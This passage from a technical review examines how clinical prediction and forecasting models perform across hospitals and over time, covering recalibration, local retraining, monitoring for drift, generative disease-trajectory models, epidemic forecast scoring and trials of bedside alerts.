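Averages across studies can also hide variation. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) combined four studies of models that identify emergency patients likely to deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled AUROC was 0.874, and the 95% confidence interval for that average was 0.845 to 0.898. The prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new setting, was wider, from 0.803 to 0.922. It is more relevant to a hospital considering such a model, although four studies are few for estimating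 it.

Leave-one-hospital-out testing measures how much a model's accuracy varies between hospitals. Developers train the model on every hospital except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each has been the test hospital. If five hospitals score 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.66, the average of 0.80 is respectable, but developers need to find out why the model did worse at the last hospital. The results are weak evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital unlike all five, such as one in another country or with a different record system.

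Results should also be reported separately for each patient group, because a model that is accurate on average can still perform poorly for one group, just as it can at one hospital. Accuracy is hard to measure in small groups. If a model detects 8 of 20 ill patients in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from about 19% to 64%, so a hospital may have to combine several years of data. Leaving out a group because it is small would hide any poor performance there.

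### Correcting the probabilities

The cheapest remedy is recalibration, which keeps the model and adjusts its predicted risks:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the original risk, p′ is the corrected risk, and logit means the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The hospital estimates a and b from local patients whose outcomes it knows. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.8, and the model predicts a 10% risk for a patient. The logit of 0.10 is −2.20, so the corrected logit is 0.5 + 0.8 × (−2.20), or −1.26, which is a risk of 22%. A predicted risk of 90% rises only to 91%.

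If the two hospitals differed only in how often the outcome occurred, b would be 1 and a would be the natural logarithm of the ratio of their odds of that outcome. For death rates of 7% and 19%, a is 1.14, and a predicted risk of 10% becomes 26%.

Recalibration suits a model that ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities. A model that predicts deaths after surgery appears to fit this description. Yesil (2026), in *AI Predicts Postoperative Mortality in 11 Milliseconds*, describes it as accurate but not ready for use because of calibration problems at individual sites.

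The correction cannot improve the ranking, because patients stay in the same order as long as b is positive. It can also leave errors within groups. If the predicted risks are too low for men and too high for women by the same amount, a may be close to zero and correct neither error.

### Training on local patients

Tranchellini and colleagues tested whether a hospital should import a sepsis model or train its own. The table gives AUROCs for one type of neural network. The last three columns show models trained from scratch on different shares of the local data.

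| Trained on → used on | Imported unchanged | 5% of local data | 20% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV → HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| eICU → HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.748 |
| HiRID → MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| HiRID → eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.702 |

With little local data, importing a model was usually better than starting from scratch. With all of it, local training won every time.

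A hospital can also combine the two. With up to about 8,000 local stays, retraining the imported model on local patients worked best, followed closely by pooling both hospitals' data. Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, domain adaptation gave the most stable gains. This method trains on both hospitals' data and penalizes differences between the network's internal representations of them. Above 32,000 stays, pooling or purely local training did as well or better. Fine-tuning, the usual choice in earlier research, consistently did worse.

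Even with all the local data, this network's AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, so much of the difficulty came from the task or the data rather than from moving the network to a new hospital. Models trained on local data also reproduce its errors, such as missing labels for sepsis cases that doctors overlooked. Every retrained model needs to be tested again, and according to the delirium review, health systems may not be able to maintain the staff and data quality that repeated retraining requires.

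Zhu and colleagues point out that domain adaptation can also remove information about the disease if one hospital's patients really are sicker, because it makes the two hospitals' data look alike to the network.

### Training across hospitals without moving the data

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling records. In federated training, a central server sends the same model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients and returns only the updated weights. The server averages them, usually in proportion to each hospital's number of patients, and sends out the new version for another round. If a weight is 0.40 at a hospital with 3,000 patients and 0.80 at one with 1,000, the shared weight becomes 0.50.

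In federated training, the patients' records never leave the hospitals, although the weights each hospital returns can reveal some information about the records unless the system adds further protection. The method does not make the records comparable, so if one hospital reports glucose in mg/dL and another in mmol/L, their weights will conflict. A small hospital with unusual patients has little influence on the averaged weights. Like pooled training, federated training aims for a low average error across all the hospitals, so the model can learn the same shortcut when disease rates differ between them.

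### Looking for evidence that stays the same

Zhu and colleagues designed their method, DISCERN, to remove such shortcuts. They illustrate the idea with a simple calculation, explained here with age as the background factor. In one hypothetical study, 90% of the ill people are old and 90% of the healthy people are young, so a rule based only on age is wrong 10% of the time. In another, the pattern is reversed, and the same rule is wrong 90% of the time. The calculation also includes a measurement that rises by equal amounts with age and with illness. A rule that first subtracts the effect of age from this measurement is wrong only 2.3% of the time in both studies.

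Real models do not know in advance which factors to subtract. DISCERN compares at least three groups of patients from different settings and looks for a combination of measurements, U, that varies between them among people in the same state of health. It then calculates

evidence = ln[P(all data | ill) / P(all data | healthy)] − ln[P(U | ill) / P(U | healthy)]

which removes what U alone would suggest about the disease.

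In simulations with a reversed enrolment pattern, the correction raised the AUROC for the hidden disease state from 0.04 to 0.88 when the researchers gave the model the true underlying factors. The AUROC was only 0.12 when the model had to learn those factors from the simulated measurements.

The results on real patients are more modest. DISCERN predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.818 when trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV, and 0.812 when the datasets were swapped. A comparable network without the method scored 0.036 and 0.035 lower, respectively. However, a simple early-fusion model with a different design reached 0.808 on MIMIC-IV, and an existing general-purpose method reached 0.820. On Alzheimer's data with an older test group, an earlier version of DISCERN did worse than early fusion (0.711 against 0.738).

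The mathematical guarantee covers changes in who enters the data, but not changes in scanners, laboratory methods or labels. Removing a shortcut lowers performance where the shortcut still works. In a simulated group with an even stronger enrolment pattern, the uncorrected model scored 0.995 and the corrected one 0.880.

### Changes within one hospital

A model can also lose accuracy over time at the same hospital. *AI Predicts ICU Readmissions After Heart Surgery* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a model that predicts which heart surgery patients will return to intensive care became less accurate when researchers tested it across treatment eras.

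Replacing a hospital's record system can change a model's inputs overnight. If the new system stores oxygen flow under a different code, the live model may find no value, fill in the average and give patients on high-flow oxygen a lower risk. Running both systems on the same patients before the switch would reveal this problem, but not later changes in testing habits, such as doctors adding a lactate test to every admission because of the new order screen.

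The pandemic changed patients, treatment and testing at once. The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alarm in April 2020 because the change in patients was causing false alarms, as Finlayson and colleagues described in 2021. New models could not readily replace older ones. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a review that rated almost all of 232 COVID-19 prediction models at high or unclear risk of bias. A model trained on patients from the spring of 2020 would also reflect death rates from before steroid treatment and vaccines.

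Sometimes the model itself causes the change. After the delirium alarms began at Mount Sinai Morningside, the monthly detection rate rose from 9.2% to 19.6%, although the patients were slightly younger. Staff were probably finding cases they would previously have missed, so the same label now covered a different group of patients. Conversely, if alarms lead doctors to prevent deaths, recalibrating the model to the lower death rate could make it miss patients who still need treatment.

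### How soon monitoring can detect a drop

Suppose a model makes predictions for 50 patients a week and gives them an average 10% risk of death within 30 days. The true rate then rises to 15%. The hospital expects 5 deaths a week but has 7.5. To avoid reacting to chance, it investigates only when the excess is more than three standard deviations. After k weeks of admissions,

average excess = 2.5k

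limit = 3 × √(50k × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 6.4√k

The excess passes the limit in the seventh week, when the hospital has roughly an even chance of noticing the problem. It must then wait 30 days for the last patients' outcomes, so detection takes about 11 weeks. If the outcome were death within a year, detection would take more than 13 months.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the death rate rose to only 12%, the hospital would need about 41 weeks of admissions, plus the wait for outcomes. By the same three-standard-deviation rule, detecting a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75 would take about a year of admissions, even if the original value were known exactly. A hospital that reviews only the AUROC can therefore miss a calibration problem for months.

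Inputs arrive immediately, so a hospital can check each day for missing values, unusual averages and changes in how often staff order tests. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* examines whether such changes in MIMIC-IV are associated with changes in the accuracy of models that predict death. Input checks can quickly detect a lost laboratory feed or a new unit, but many input changes are harmless. The checks can also miss a serious problem. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose measurements look the same as before, every input check will pass even though the predicted risks are twice what they should be.

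## Forecasting illness, epidemics and demand for care

Changes in patients and treatment matter more the further ahead a forecast extends. Intensive care alarms cover the coming hours, hospitals need to know how many beds they will fill tomorrow, and epidemic forecasts usually cover the next few weeks. Some newer models are meant to forecast a person's illnesses over 20 years.

### Simulating one patient's future

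Generative patient-history models use the same method as language models, but with medical events in place of words. The training data are long sequences of diagnoses and other events, and the model learns to predict the next event from all the earlier ones. Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained on British data, covers more than 1,000 diseases. It works in four steps:

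1. The model receives a person's diagnoses and the age at each one, with sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.
2. It calculates a rate for every possible next event. Suppose a man's rates are 0.05 a year for heart failure, 0.03 for death and 0.42 for everything else combined. The total is 0.50, so the average wait is two years, and the next event has a 10% chance of being heart failure.
3. It draws a waiting time and an event at random according to these rates, and adds them to the history.
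4. It recalculates the rates and repeats the process until the simulated person dies or reaches the end of the forecast period.

Repeating the simulation gives a probability. If heart failure occurs within five years in 9 of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 15%. This estimate is coarse for rare diseases. With 60 runs, a patient whose true risk is 1% has a 55% chance of getting an estimated risk of zero. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* that accuracy rose with the number of runs and began to level off at about 64. The number of runs affected accuracy most for first diagnoses of disease.

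### Patients who leave the data or die first

Suppose researchers follow 100 people with high blood pressure for two years. In the first year, 10 develop heart failure and 20 die without it. At the end of that year, 20 of the other 70 move away, and the researchers lose track of them. In the second year, 5 of the remaining 50 develop heart failure and 10 die without it.

| Treatment of the data | Calculation | Two-year risk of heart failure |
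|---|---|---|
| Count those who moved as healthy | 15/100 | 15% |
| Allow for moves and deaths | 10% + 70% × 5/50 | 17% |
| Treat deaths like moves | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 19% |

The people who moved are censored, meaning that their outcome after a certain date is unknown. The 17% is right if they had the same later risk as those who stayed. Death is a competing risk, since someone who has died can no longer develop heart failure. The 19% is too high for planning care because it estimates the share of people who would develop heart failure if nobody died of anything else first.

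A simulation that includes death allows for competing risks automatically, but a model can also be trained to account for them. In *Artificial Intelligence for Multiple Long-Term Conditions*, Yau describes SurvivEHR, a model trained on the records of 23 million British primary care patients. For each possible next event, it estimates the chance that the event will come first and when it would happen. Its simulated histories are of little use beyond three or four events. The team accepted this limit because a model trained to generate longer histories might reproduce parts of real patients' records.

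Censoring is harder to handle, because a patient whose record has no new entries may be healthy, have moved or have died elsewhere. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes Epic's latest model, which marks long periods without entries at the end of a record but cannot tell these cases apart. The model therefore forecasts only recorded deaths, and the Massachusetts comparison showed that American hospital records can miss a quarter of deaths or more.

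Incomplete simulations cause a similar problem. Epic's team discards any simulated future that reaches its length limit before either the outcome or the end of the forecast period. Suppose that 6 of 60 simulations contain a death, 40 reach the end of the period without one, and 14 stop early. The estimated risk is 6/46, or 13%. If all 14 would have ended without a death, the estimate should have been 6/60, or 10%. This problem most affects patients with many events in their records.

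### How accurate the largest models are

In *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ReClaim on insurance claims and tested it in much the same way as Delphi-2M. The table gives AUROCs averaged over about 1,000 diseases.

| Model | Training population | New people, same source | Later years | Other sources |
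|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | 402,799 British volunteers | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 (Danish registries) |
| ReClaim | More than 200 million insured Americans | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 and 0.70 (American health records) |

Delphi's score of 0.76 is for predicting the next diagnosis, which often follows within weeks of the last one as doctors investigate an illness. The score is 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. The Danish result is encouraging because Shmatko and colleagues did not retrain the model and the registries lacked data on smoking, drinking and weight.

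ReClaim beat Delphi by 0.06 on American claims but by only 0.02 on records from Yale's health system, so it lost much of its advantage there. Separate models that Ma and colleagues built for each disease did worst in later years, with an average AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

Epic's model has 4.3 billion weights, compared with 1.7 billion for ReClaim and 2.2 million for Delphi, and was trained on data from 172 million patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues tested it on other patients from the same database.

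| Forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First diagnosis of dementia within two years | 0.926 |
| First diagnosis of heart failure within two years | 0.902 |
| Heart attack within two years | 0.816 |
| First diagnosis of asthma within two years, adults | 0.769 |
| First diagnosis of asthma within two years, ages 12 to 17 | 0.742 |
| Death within 30 days of hospital admission | 0.942 |
| Death within a year of an outpatient visit | 0.921 |
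| Death within 30 days of entering a hospice | 0.821 |

These figures are not comparable with Delphi's average, which comes from comparing people of similar age. Ranking an 80-year-old above a 30-year-old for dementia risk is easy, and such pairs raise an AUROC calculated across adults of all ages. In a hospice, nearly everyone is close to death, which makes it harder to rank patients by their risk of dying.

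Epic's larger model, trained on more data, cut errors in predicted blood test results by 18% to 46% compared with its previous model, but AUROCs for new diseases changed by less than 0.02 in either direction. An earlier version beat models built for a single disease on all six new diagnoses by AUPRC, but on only one by AUROC. A hospital interested in one disease may therefore still do better with a model built for that disease. Delphi, for example, predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c.

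Delphi's predicted disease rates closely matched the observed rates within five-year age groups, and Waxler and colleagues found good agreement between the predicted and actual numbers of visits patients made in a year. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports ratios of observed to expected events near 1, but the ratio can be near 1 even when predicted risks are too high for some patients and too low for others. Epic's team cautions that its tests on past records do not establish that the simulated probabilities are calibrated risks for individuals.

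Even when a model's averages are accurate, any one person's future health remains hard to predict. When Delphi simulated people's lives from age 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions based on age and sex alone. After 20 years, Delphi's figure was below 14%. The simulations are more useful for estimating how much disease a population will have than for predicting what will happen to one person.

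Two features of medical records can make these models look better than they are. First, *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* warns that repeated events inflate accuracy, since a patient with diabetes will probably have the same code at the next visit. Second, the future events in a record include doctors' decisions, so they are "not purely biological", as *Medical world models* (2026) puts it. For example, when Epic's earlier model flagged a disease weeks before diagnosis, the doctors may already have been looking for it.

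### How a volunteer cohort biases forecasts

Delphi's training data come from UK Biobank, which recruited people mostly aged 40 to 70. The volunteers are wealthier, better educated and more likely to be white than the British population as a whole, so a model trained on them can underestimate illness in poorer groups.

Participants also had to be alive to join. Suppose that 100 people develop an aggressive cancer at 45 and 60 of them die before 55. A study that recruits at 55 can enrol only the 40 survivors. Its data will understate how common the cancer was at 45 and show no deaths in the first ten years after it developed.

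Gaps in the linked data cause a further bias. Some volunteers had no hospital records, so their histories lacked diseases that hospitals usually diagnose. Delphi learned this pattern and predicted sepsis at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. Some of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute part of such patterns to the way UK Biobank assembled its data.

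### Counting an epidemic while it happens

Epidemic forecasters first need to know how many people are ill now, and every signal is late or indirect. Case reports depend on who gets tested. Hospital admissions are more consistent, but they follow infection by a week or more. Wastewater contains virus from people who never see a doctor, and it can give earlier notice. However, rain dilutes the virus, and laboratories cannot easily convert its concentration into a number of infected people. Internet search data are available almost at once, but they reflect news coverage as well as illness.

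One way to combine these signals is with a model that treats new infections as a hidden quantity. The model assumes a share and a delay for each signal, for example that 1% of infected people enter hospital about ten days later. It then finds the course of infections that best fits all the signals together. If a new variant sends only 0.5% of people to hospital, a model that still assumes 1% will estimate only half the true number of infections from admissions, and a mismatch with the wastewater data may be the first sign of the error. Simpler models predict next week's admissions directly from recent values of each signal.

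The latest counts are also incomplete, because hospitals and laboratories report late. Suppose a region has 1,000 admissions every week, and its health agency receives 60% of reports in the first week, 90% by the second and all by the third. The last three weekly counts are then 1,000, 900 and 600, which looks like a rapid decline. Forecasters correct for this by dividing each count by the share of reports that has usually arrived by that point, so 600 becomes 600/0.6 = 1,000. But if a holiday cuts the first week's share to 40%, the agency counts only 400 admissions, and the correction gives 400/0.6, or about 667, which again looks like a decline.

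Researchers who test a forecasting method on past epidemics need the counts that were available on each forecast date. Using counts revised later would be data leakage, because no forecaster had them at the time.

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of an indirect signal. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate doctor visits for flu-like illness from searches. Its developers had compared 50 million common search terms with official figures and kept the 45 that fitted best. It underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice the official figure. Lazer and colleagues showed in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and that a simple projection from official data several weeks old was more accurate.

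Google considered so many search terms that some had matched past flu seasons by chance or because they were also popular in winter. Google had also changed its search engine in ways that affected what people typed. It stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. The search data still had some value, since Lazer and colleagues got better results by combining it with the official data than by using either alone.

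### Scoring a range

Epidemic forecasts usually give ranges, such as an 80% chance of 900 to 1,300 admissions. A score that only checked whether the outcome fell inside would reward absurdly wide ranges. The interval score therefore adds the width to a penalty for missing:

score = width + (2/a) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Here a is the chance that the outcome falls outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval, and lower scores are better. If 1,400 people are admitted, a forecast of 900 to 1,300 scores 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400, while a wider forecast of 700 to 1,500 scores 800. If 1,100 people are admitted, both intervals contain the outcome, and the narrower one scores better, with 400 compared with 800.

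The factor 2/a means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they believe. For an 80% interval, the factor is 10. Raising the upper limit by one admission adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten points if the outcome is higher still. This lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of such an outcome is above 10%, which is the chance that a correct 80% interval leaves above its upper limit. The weighted interval score (WIS), which forecasting competitions use, combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the median forecast.

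### What the forecast hubs have found

In a forecast hub, many research teams predict the same numbers every week, before anyone knows the outcome. FluSight, the American influenza hub, collects forecasts of hospital admissions for the country and each state. Hubs compare the teams with a simple baseline and with an ensemble that combines their forecasts. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes the COVID-19 hub, whose baseline repeated the last observed value and whose main ensemble from late 2021 took the median of the eligible forecasts. If five models predict 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 5,000 admissions, the median is 1,000, while the average is 1,760.

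A naive forecast can be hard to beat. In a comparison of 5,060 influenza forecasts, *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) gives the naive forecast an average weighted interval score of 22.3, where lower is better. A model that fits a smooth curve to recent admissions scored 30, which is 35% worse, and the ensemble scored 19.6, which is 12% better. Cramer and colleagues found in 2022 that the COVID-19 hub's ensemble predicted deaths more accurately overall than any of the models in it, although individual models can be more accurate in particular weeks.

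Past rankings are a poor guide to which single model to trust. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) follows one model, Influpaint, through several seasons of FluSight. In 2023–24 it ranked 24th of 27 by weighted interval score (WIS), and its 90% intervals contained the outcome only 72% of the time. After further development, it ranked first of 36 in 2024–25. Its rank also depended on the measure, since it came 11th that season on a relative version of WIS.

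In the 2025–26 season, the FluSight ensemble also beat a prediction market in which people bet on the number of influenza admissions. According to *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026), the market ranked at the 17th percentile of FluSight models. On two of three measures, the best combination of the ensemble and the market gave the market no weight.

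Turning points are the hardest to forecast and matter most to hospitals. Suppose admissions have grown by 20% a week to 1,000. A model that continues the trend predicts 1,728 in three weeks. If the epidemic has just peaked and admissions instead fall by 10% a week, the outcome is 729, which is much closer to the 1,000 predicted by a baseline that assumes no change. Taking the median of several models' forecasts doesn't prevent this error when most of them predict continued growth. *Forecasting local hospital bed demand for COVID-19*, which describes a tool tested on German hospitals and regions, also found that accuracy fell around turning points. Forecasts based on a hospital's own catchment area worked better than those based on state or national data.

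### Beds and emergency departments

*Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting* describes how hospitals have traditionally planned staffing from past averages, the calendar and managers' judgement. A new method has to be more accurate than these, which already capture much of the weekly and seasonal pattern. *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting* reviews earlier statistical forecasts, which had average errors of 9% to 13% for three American emergency departments and 11% for daily admissions in Queensland. These figures are of little use without the errors of the traditional methods on the same days.

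King and colleagues made such a comparison in 2022 for a system designed to run on live records at a London teaching hospital. The system estimates the chance of admission for each patient already in the emergency department and adds up these chances. For example, four patients with chances of 90%, 50%, 40% and 20% are expected to need two beds. The system then adds an estimate for patients who have not yet arrived.

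| Period | Average error, new system | Average error, benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 4.0 admissions (17%) | 6.5 admissions (32%) |
| During the pandemic | 4.2 admissions (30%) | 4.9 admissions (33%) |

The advantage shrank from 2.5 admissions to 0.7 after conditions changed. The comparison evaluates only the forecasts. Published evaluations of whether bed managers make better decisions with them are much rarer.

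Calibration matters more than ranking for predicting how many beds are needed. If every patient's estimated chance of admission is 5 percentage points too low, a department with 60 patients will underestimate its need by three beds, even if the model has a perfect AUROC. Overestimates for some patients and underestimates for others largely cancel out in the total.

Some error is unavoidable. If patients arrive independently of one another and the true average is 25 a day, a forecast of 25 will still miss by about 4 patients, or 16%. With an average of 200, a forecast of 200 will miss by about 11, or 6%. Percentage errors should therefore be larger at small hospitals.

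Bed forecasts also depend on when patients leave. Epic's latest model was off by 2.8 days on average when predicting adults' length of stay, and by 1.2 days for stays under a week. The team discarded simulated stays that did not finish within the length limit, so the model's accuracy is particularly hard to judge for very long stays, which block beds for weeks.

### Checking forecasts that change what happens

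A hospital that forecasts the next day's demand can check each forecast a day later and has 365 results within a year. Epidemic forecasters wait weeks, or longer if the counts are later revised, and a region usually has only one influenza peak each winter to test a method against. A 20-year forecast made for a patient in 2026 cannot be fully checked until 2046, so developers test such models on people whose later histories are already known. This measures how well the models predict illness under older treatments.

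When people act on a forecast, it becomes harder to check against what happens, whether it covers a population or a single patient. If a forecast of 2,000 admissions persuades people to get vaccinated and only 1,000 arrive, the forecast scores badly although it was useful. Short-range forecasts are less affected, because vaccination and changes in behaviour take time to reduce admissions. Over 20 years, a patient warned about heart disease may take drugs that prevent it, but doctors who respond to a deployed model can change outcomes much sooner.

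Emergency department arrivals are a fairer test of a hospital's forecasts than occupied beds. Managers who expect a shortage can postpone operations, which keeps the number of occupied beds below the forecast but changes emergency arrivals much less. Occupied beds also cannot exceed the beds available, so a model trained on a hospital that is often full will learn its capacity instead of the demand. Recording postponed operations and patients waiting for a bed alongside each forecast would let the hospital distinguish demand from capacity.

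## Effects on care and the checks required

A prediction helps a patient only if somebody acts on it in time and the action works. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) describes each of these steps in a trial at a children's hospital in Nashville. The trial used a model that predicted which children would develop a blood clot in hospital. Among children treated as usual, the model flagged 86% of those who developed a clot, with a specificity of 90%.

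The trial randomly assigned 17,427 hospital stays to usual care or to care guided by the model. In the guided group, haematologists reviewed the records of children with a predicted risk of at least 2.5%. If a blood thinner seemed suitable, they advised the ward team to start one.

| Step in the guided group | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| The model flagged the child | 974 |
| A haematologist reviewed the record | 490 |
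| The haematologist recommended a blood thinner | 287 |
| The ward team started it | 74 |

Clots occurred in 77 of 8,717 stays in the guided group and 58 of 8,710 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest reduction within the 95% confidence interval is 0.4 clots per 1,000 stays.

Much of the potential benefit was lost before any advice reached the ward teams. Nobody reviewed records at weekends or on holidays, and the haematologists judged 203 of the reviewed children unsuitable for the drug, for example because of a bleeding risk. A clot developed in 71 of the flagged stays, but only 16 of these were among the 287 stays with a recommendation. Ward teams declined three quarters of the recommendations, often because the child was about to go home.

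Their reluctance is understandable. In the usual-care group, 5.4% of flagged stays involved a clot, so a doctor who treated every flagged child would treat about 19 for each one who would otherwise have had a clot. A 2.5% risk threshold makes sense for prompting a quick look at the record, but doctors may want a higher risk before giving a drug that can cause bleeding.

### Alerts that staff ignore or receive too late

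Staff who receive too many false alarms learn to ignore the correct ones too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023.

Staff responded far more often to TREWS, a sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes 31,591 alerts from 469,419 patient encounters, or about one alert for every 15 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Delay matters in sepsis, but they evaluated only 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours.

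At clinicians' request, the developers set TREWS to raise an alarm only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This should reduce false alarms, but the remaining alarms come later in the illness.

Hospitals also limit alerts by choosing who receives them. At Duke University Hospital, a deterioration model sends an average of 8.7 notifications a day to one charge nurse, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. If each took 15 minutes to check, the nurse would spend more than two hours a day on them. Many hospitals also silence repeat alerts for some hours, which can suppress correct alarms, as the Boston sepsis study showed.

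An early alert saves little time where treatment is already fast. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomized trials of sepsis alerts. At a Thai hospital, an alert shortened the median time from triage to antibiotics from 50 to 46 minutes. In an emergency department where the median was 3.0 hours, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut it to 2.3 hours. Some of that gain may have come from the pharmacist, who could help get the drug to the patient, and not from the prediction.

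### Clinicians who trust a model too much or too little

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

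Experience only partly protects against incorrect AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after showing them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

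Clinicians also fail to use good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could consult the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. All three experiments used prepared cases, and clinicians may behave differently when they can examine the patient.

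### Comparing answered and unanswered alerts

The best-known evidence that a machine-learning alarm saves lives comes from TREWS, a sepsis alert system. Adams and colleagues (2022) monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no clinician confirmed it in that time.

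All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones or none. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and their decisions may have depended on how ill or puzzling the patient was. Suppose that 500 patients have obvious sepsis, 500 have sepsis complicated by other illnesses, and answering the alert has no effect.

| | Alert confirmed quickly | Not confirmed quickly |
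|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis, 10% die | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Complicated sepsis, 20% die | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| All patients | 13.3% die | 17.5% die |

Quick confirmation appears to prevent 4.2 deaths per 100 patients only because clinicians recognized the easier cases sooner. Adams and colleagues adjusted for measured differences between patients, such as severity of illness, but they could not adjust for differences missing from the record, such as an unusual appearance or an overstretched ward.

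The bias can also make following a recommendation look harmful. In the Nashville trial, clots developed in 9.5% of stays where the ward team followed the recommendation and 4.2% where it did not. Blood thinners prevent clots, so this probably happened because doctors gave them to the children at highest risk. Walker and colleagues found no clear difference after adjusting for predicted risk. The fair comparison is between the two randomized groups, because chance alone decided who was in each.

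### Before and after a system arrives

Nahass and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026) studied the Epic Deterioration Index, which gives hospital patients a risk score every 15 minutes, by comparing periods before and after a change in care. Pennic (2026) describes the workflow in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. When a score exceeds 60, the system sends a message to the mobile phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. It sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

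The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the rollout. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The odds of death fell by 24% based on the unadjusted figures, but by 18% after the team adjusted for differences in patients' risk, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 stays, but only 12 more stays per 100 had a call. If the calls accounted for the whole reduction, they would have prevented a death in roughly one in four of those 12 stays, which seems too many.

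The hospital group itself attributes the result to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls. Other improvements over the same years could also have contributed. Similar doubts apply to COMPOSER, a sepsis model. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after the model was introduced in emergency care.

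A stronger comparison is between patients whose highest score is just above the alert threshold and those just below it. The two groups should be very similar, but only the first triggers alerts. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method, called regression discontinuity, for the same Epic index in 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. Alerts were associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests. The estimate applies to patients near the threshold. Rapid response calls and intensive care transfers are also staff decisions, so an alert that prompts an early bedside visit could reduce rapid response calls without changing how many patients survive.

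### What randomized trials found

Trials of alerts often randomize whole wards or hospitals, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may also treat the others differently. The table includes older rule-based alerts because they also depend on how clinicians respond.

| Trial | Main outcome | With the system | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN, nursing records | Deaths in hospital | 0.55% | 0.95% |
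| SCREEN, rule-based sepsis alert | Deaths in hospital by day 90 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Septic shock alert for children | Antibiotics and fluids within an hour | 39.0% | 38.9% |
| Nashville blood clot model | Clots | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Thai sepsis alert | Antibiotics within an hour | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| ECG model for a weak heart | Condition diagnosed | 2.1% | 1.6% |

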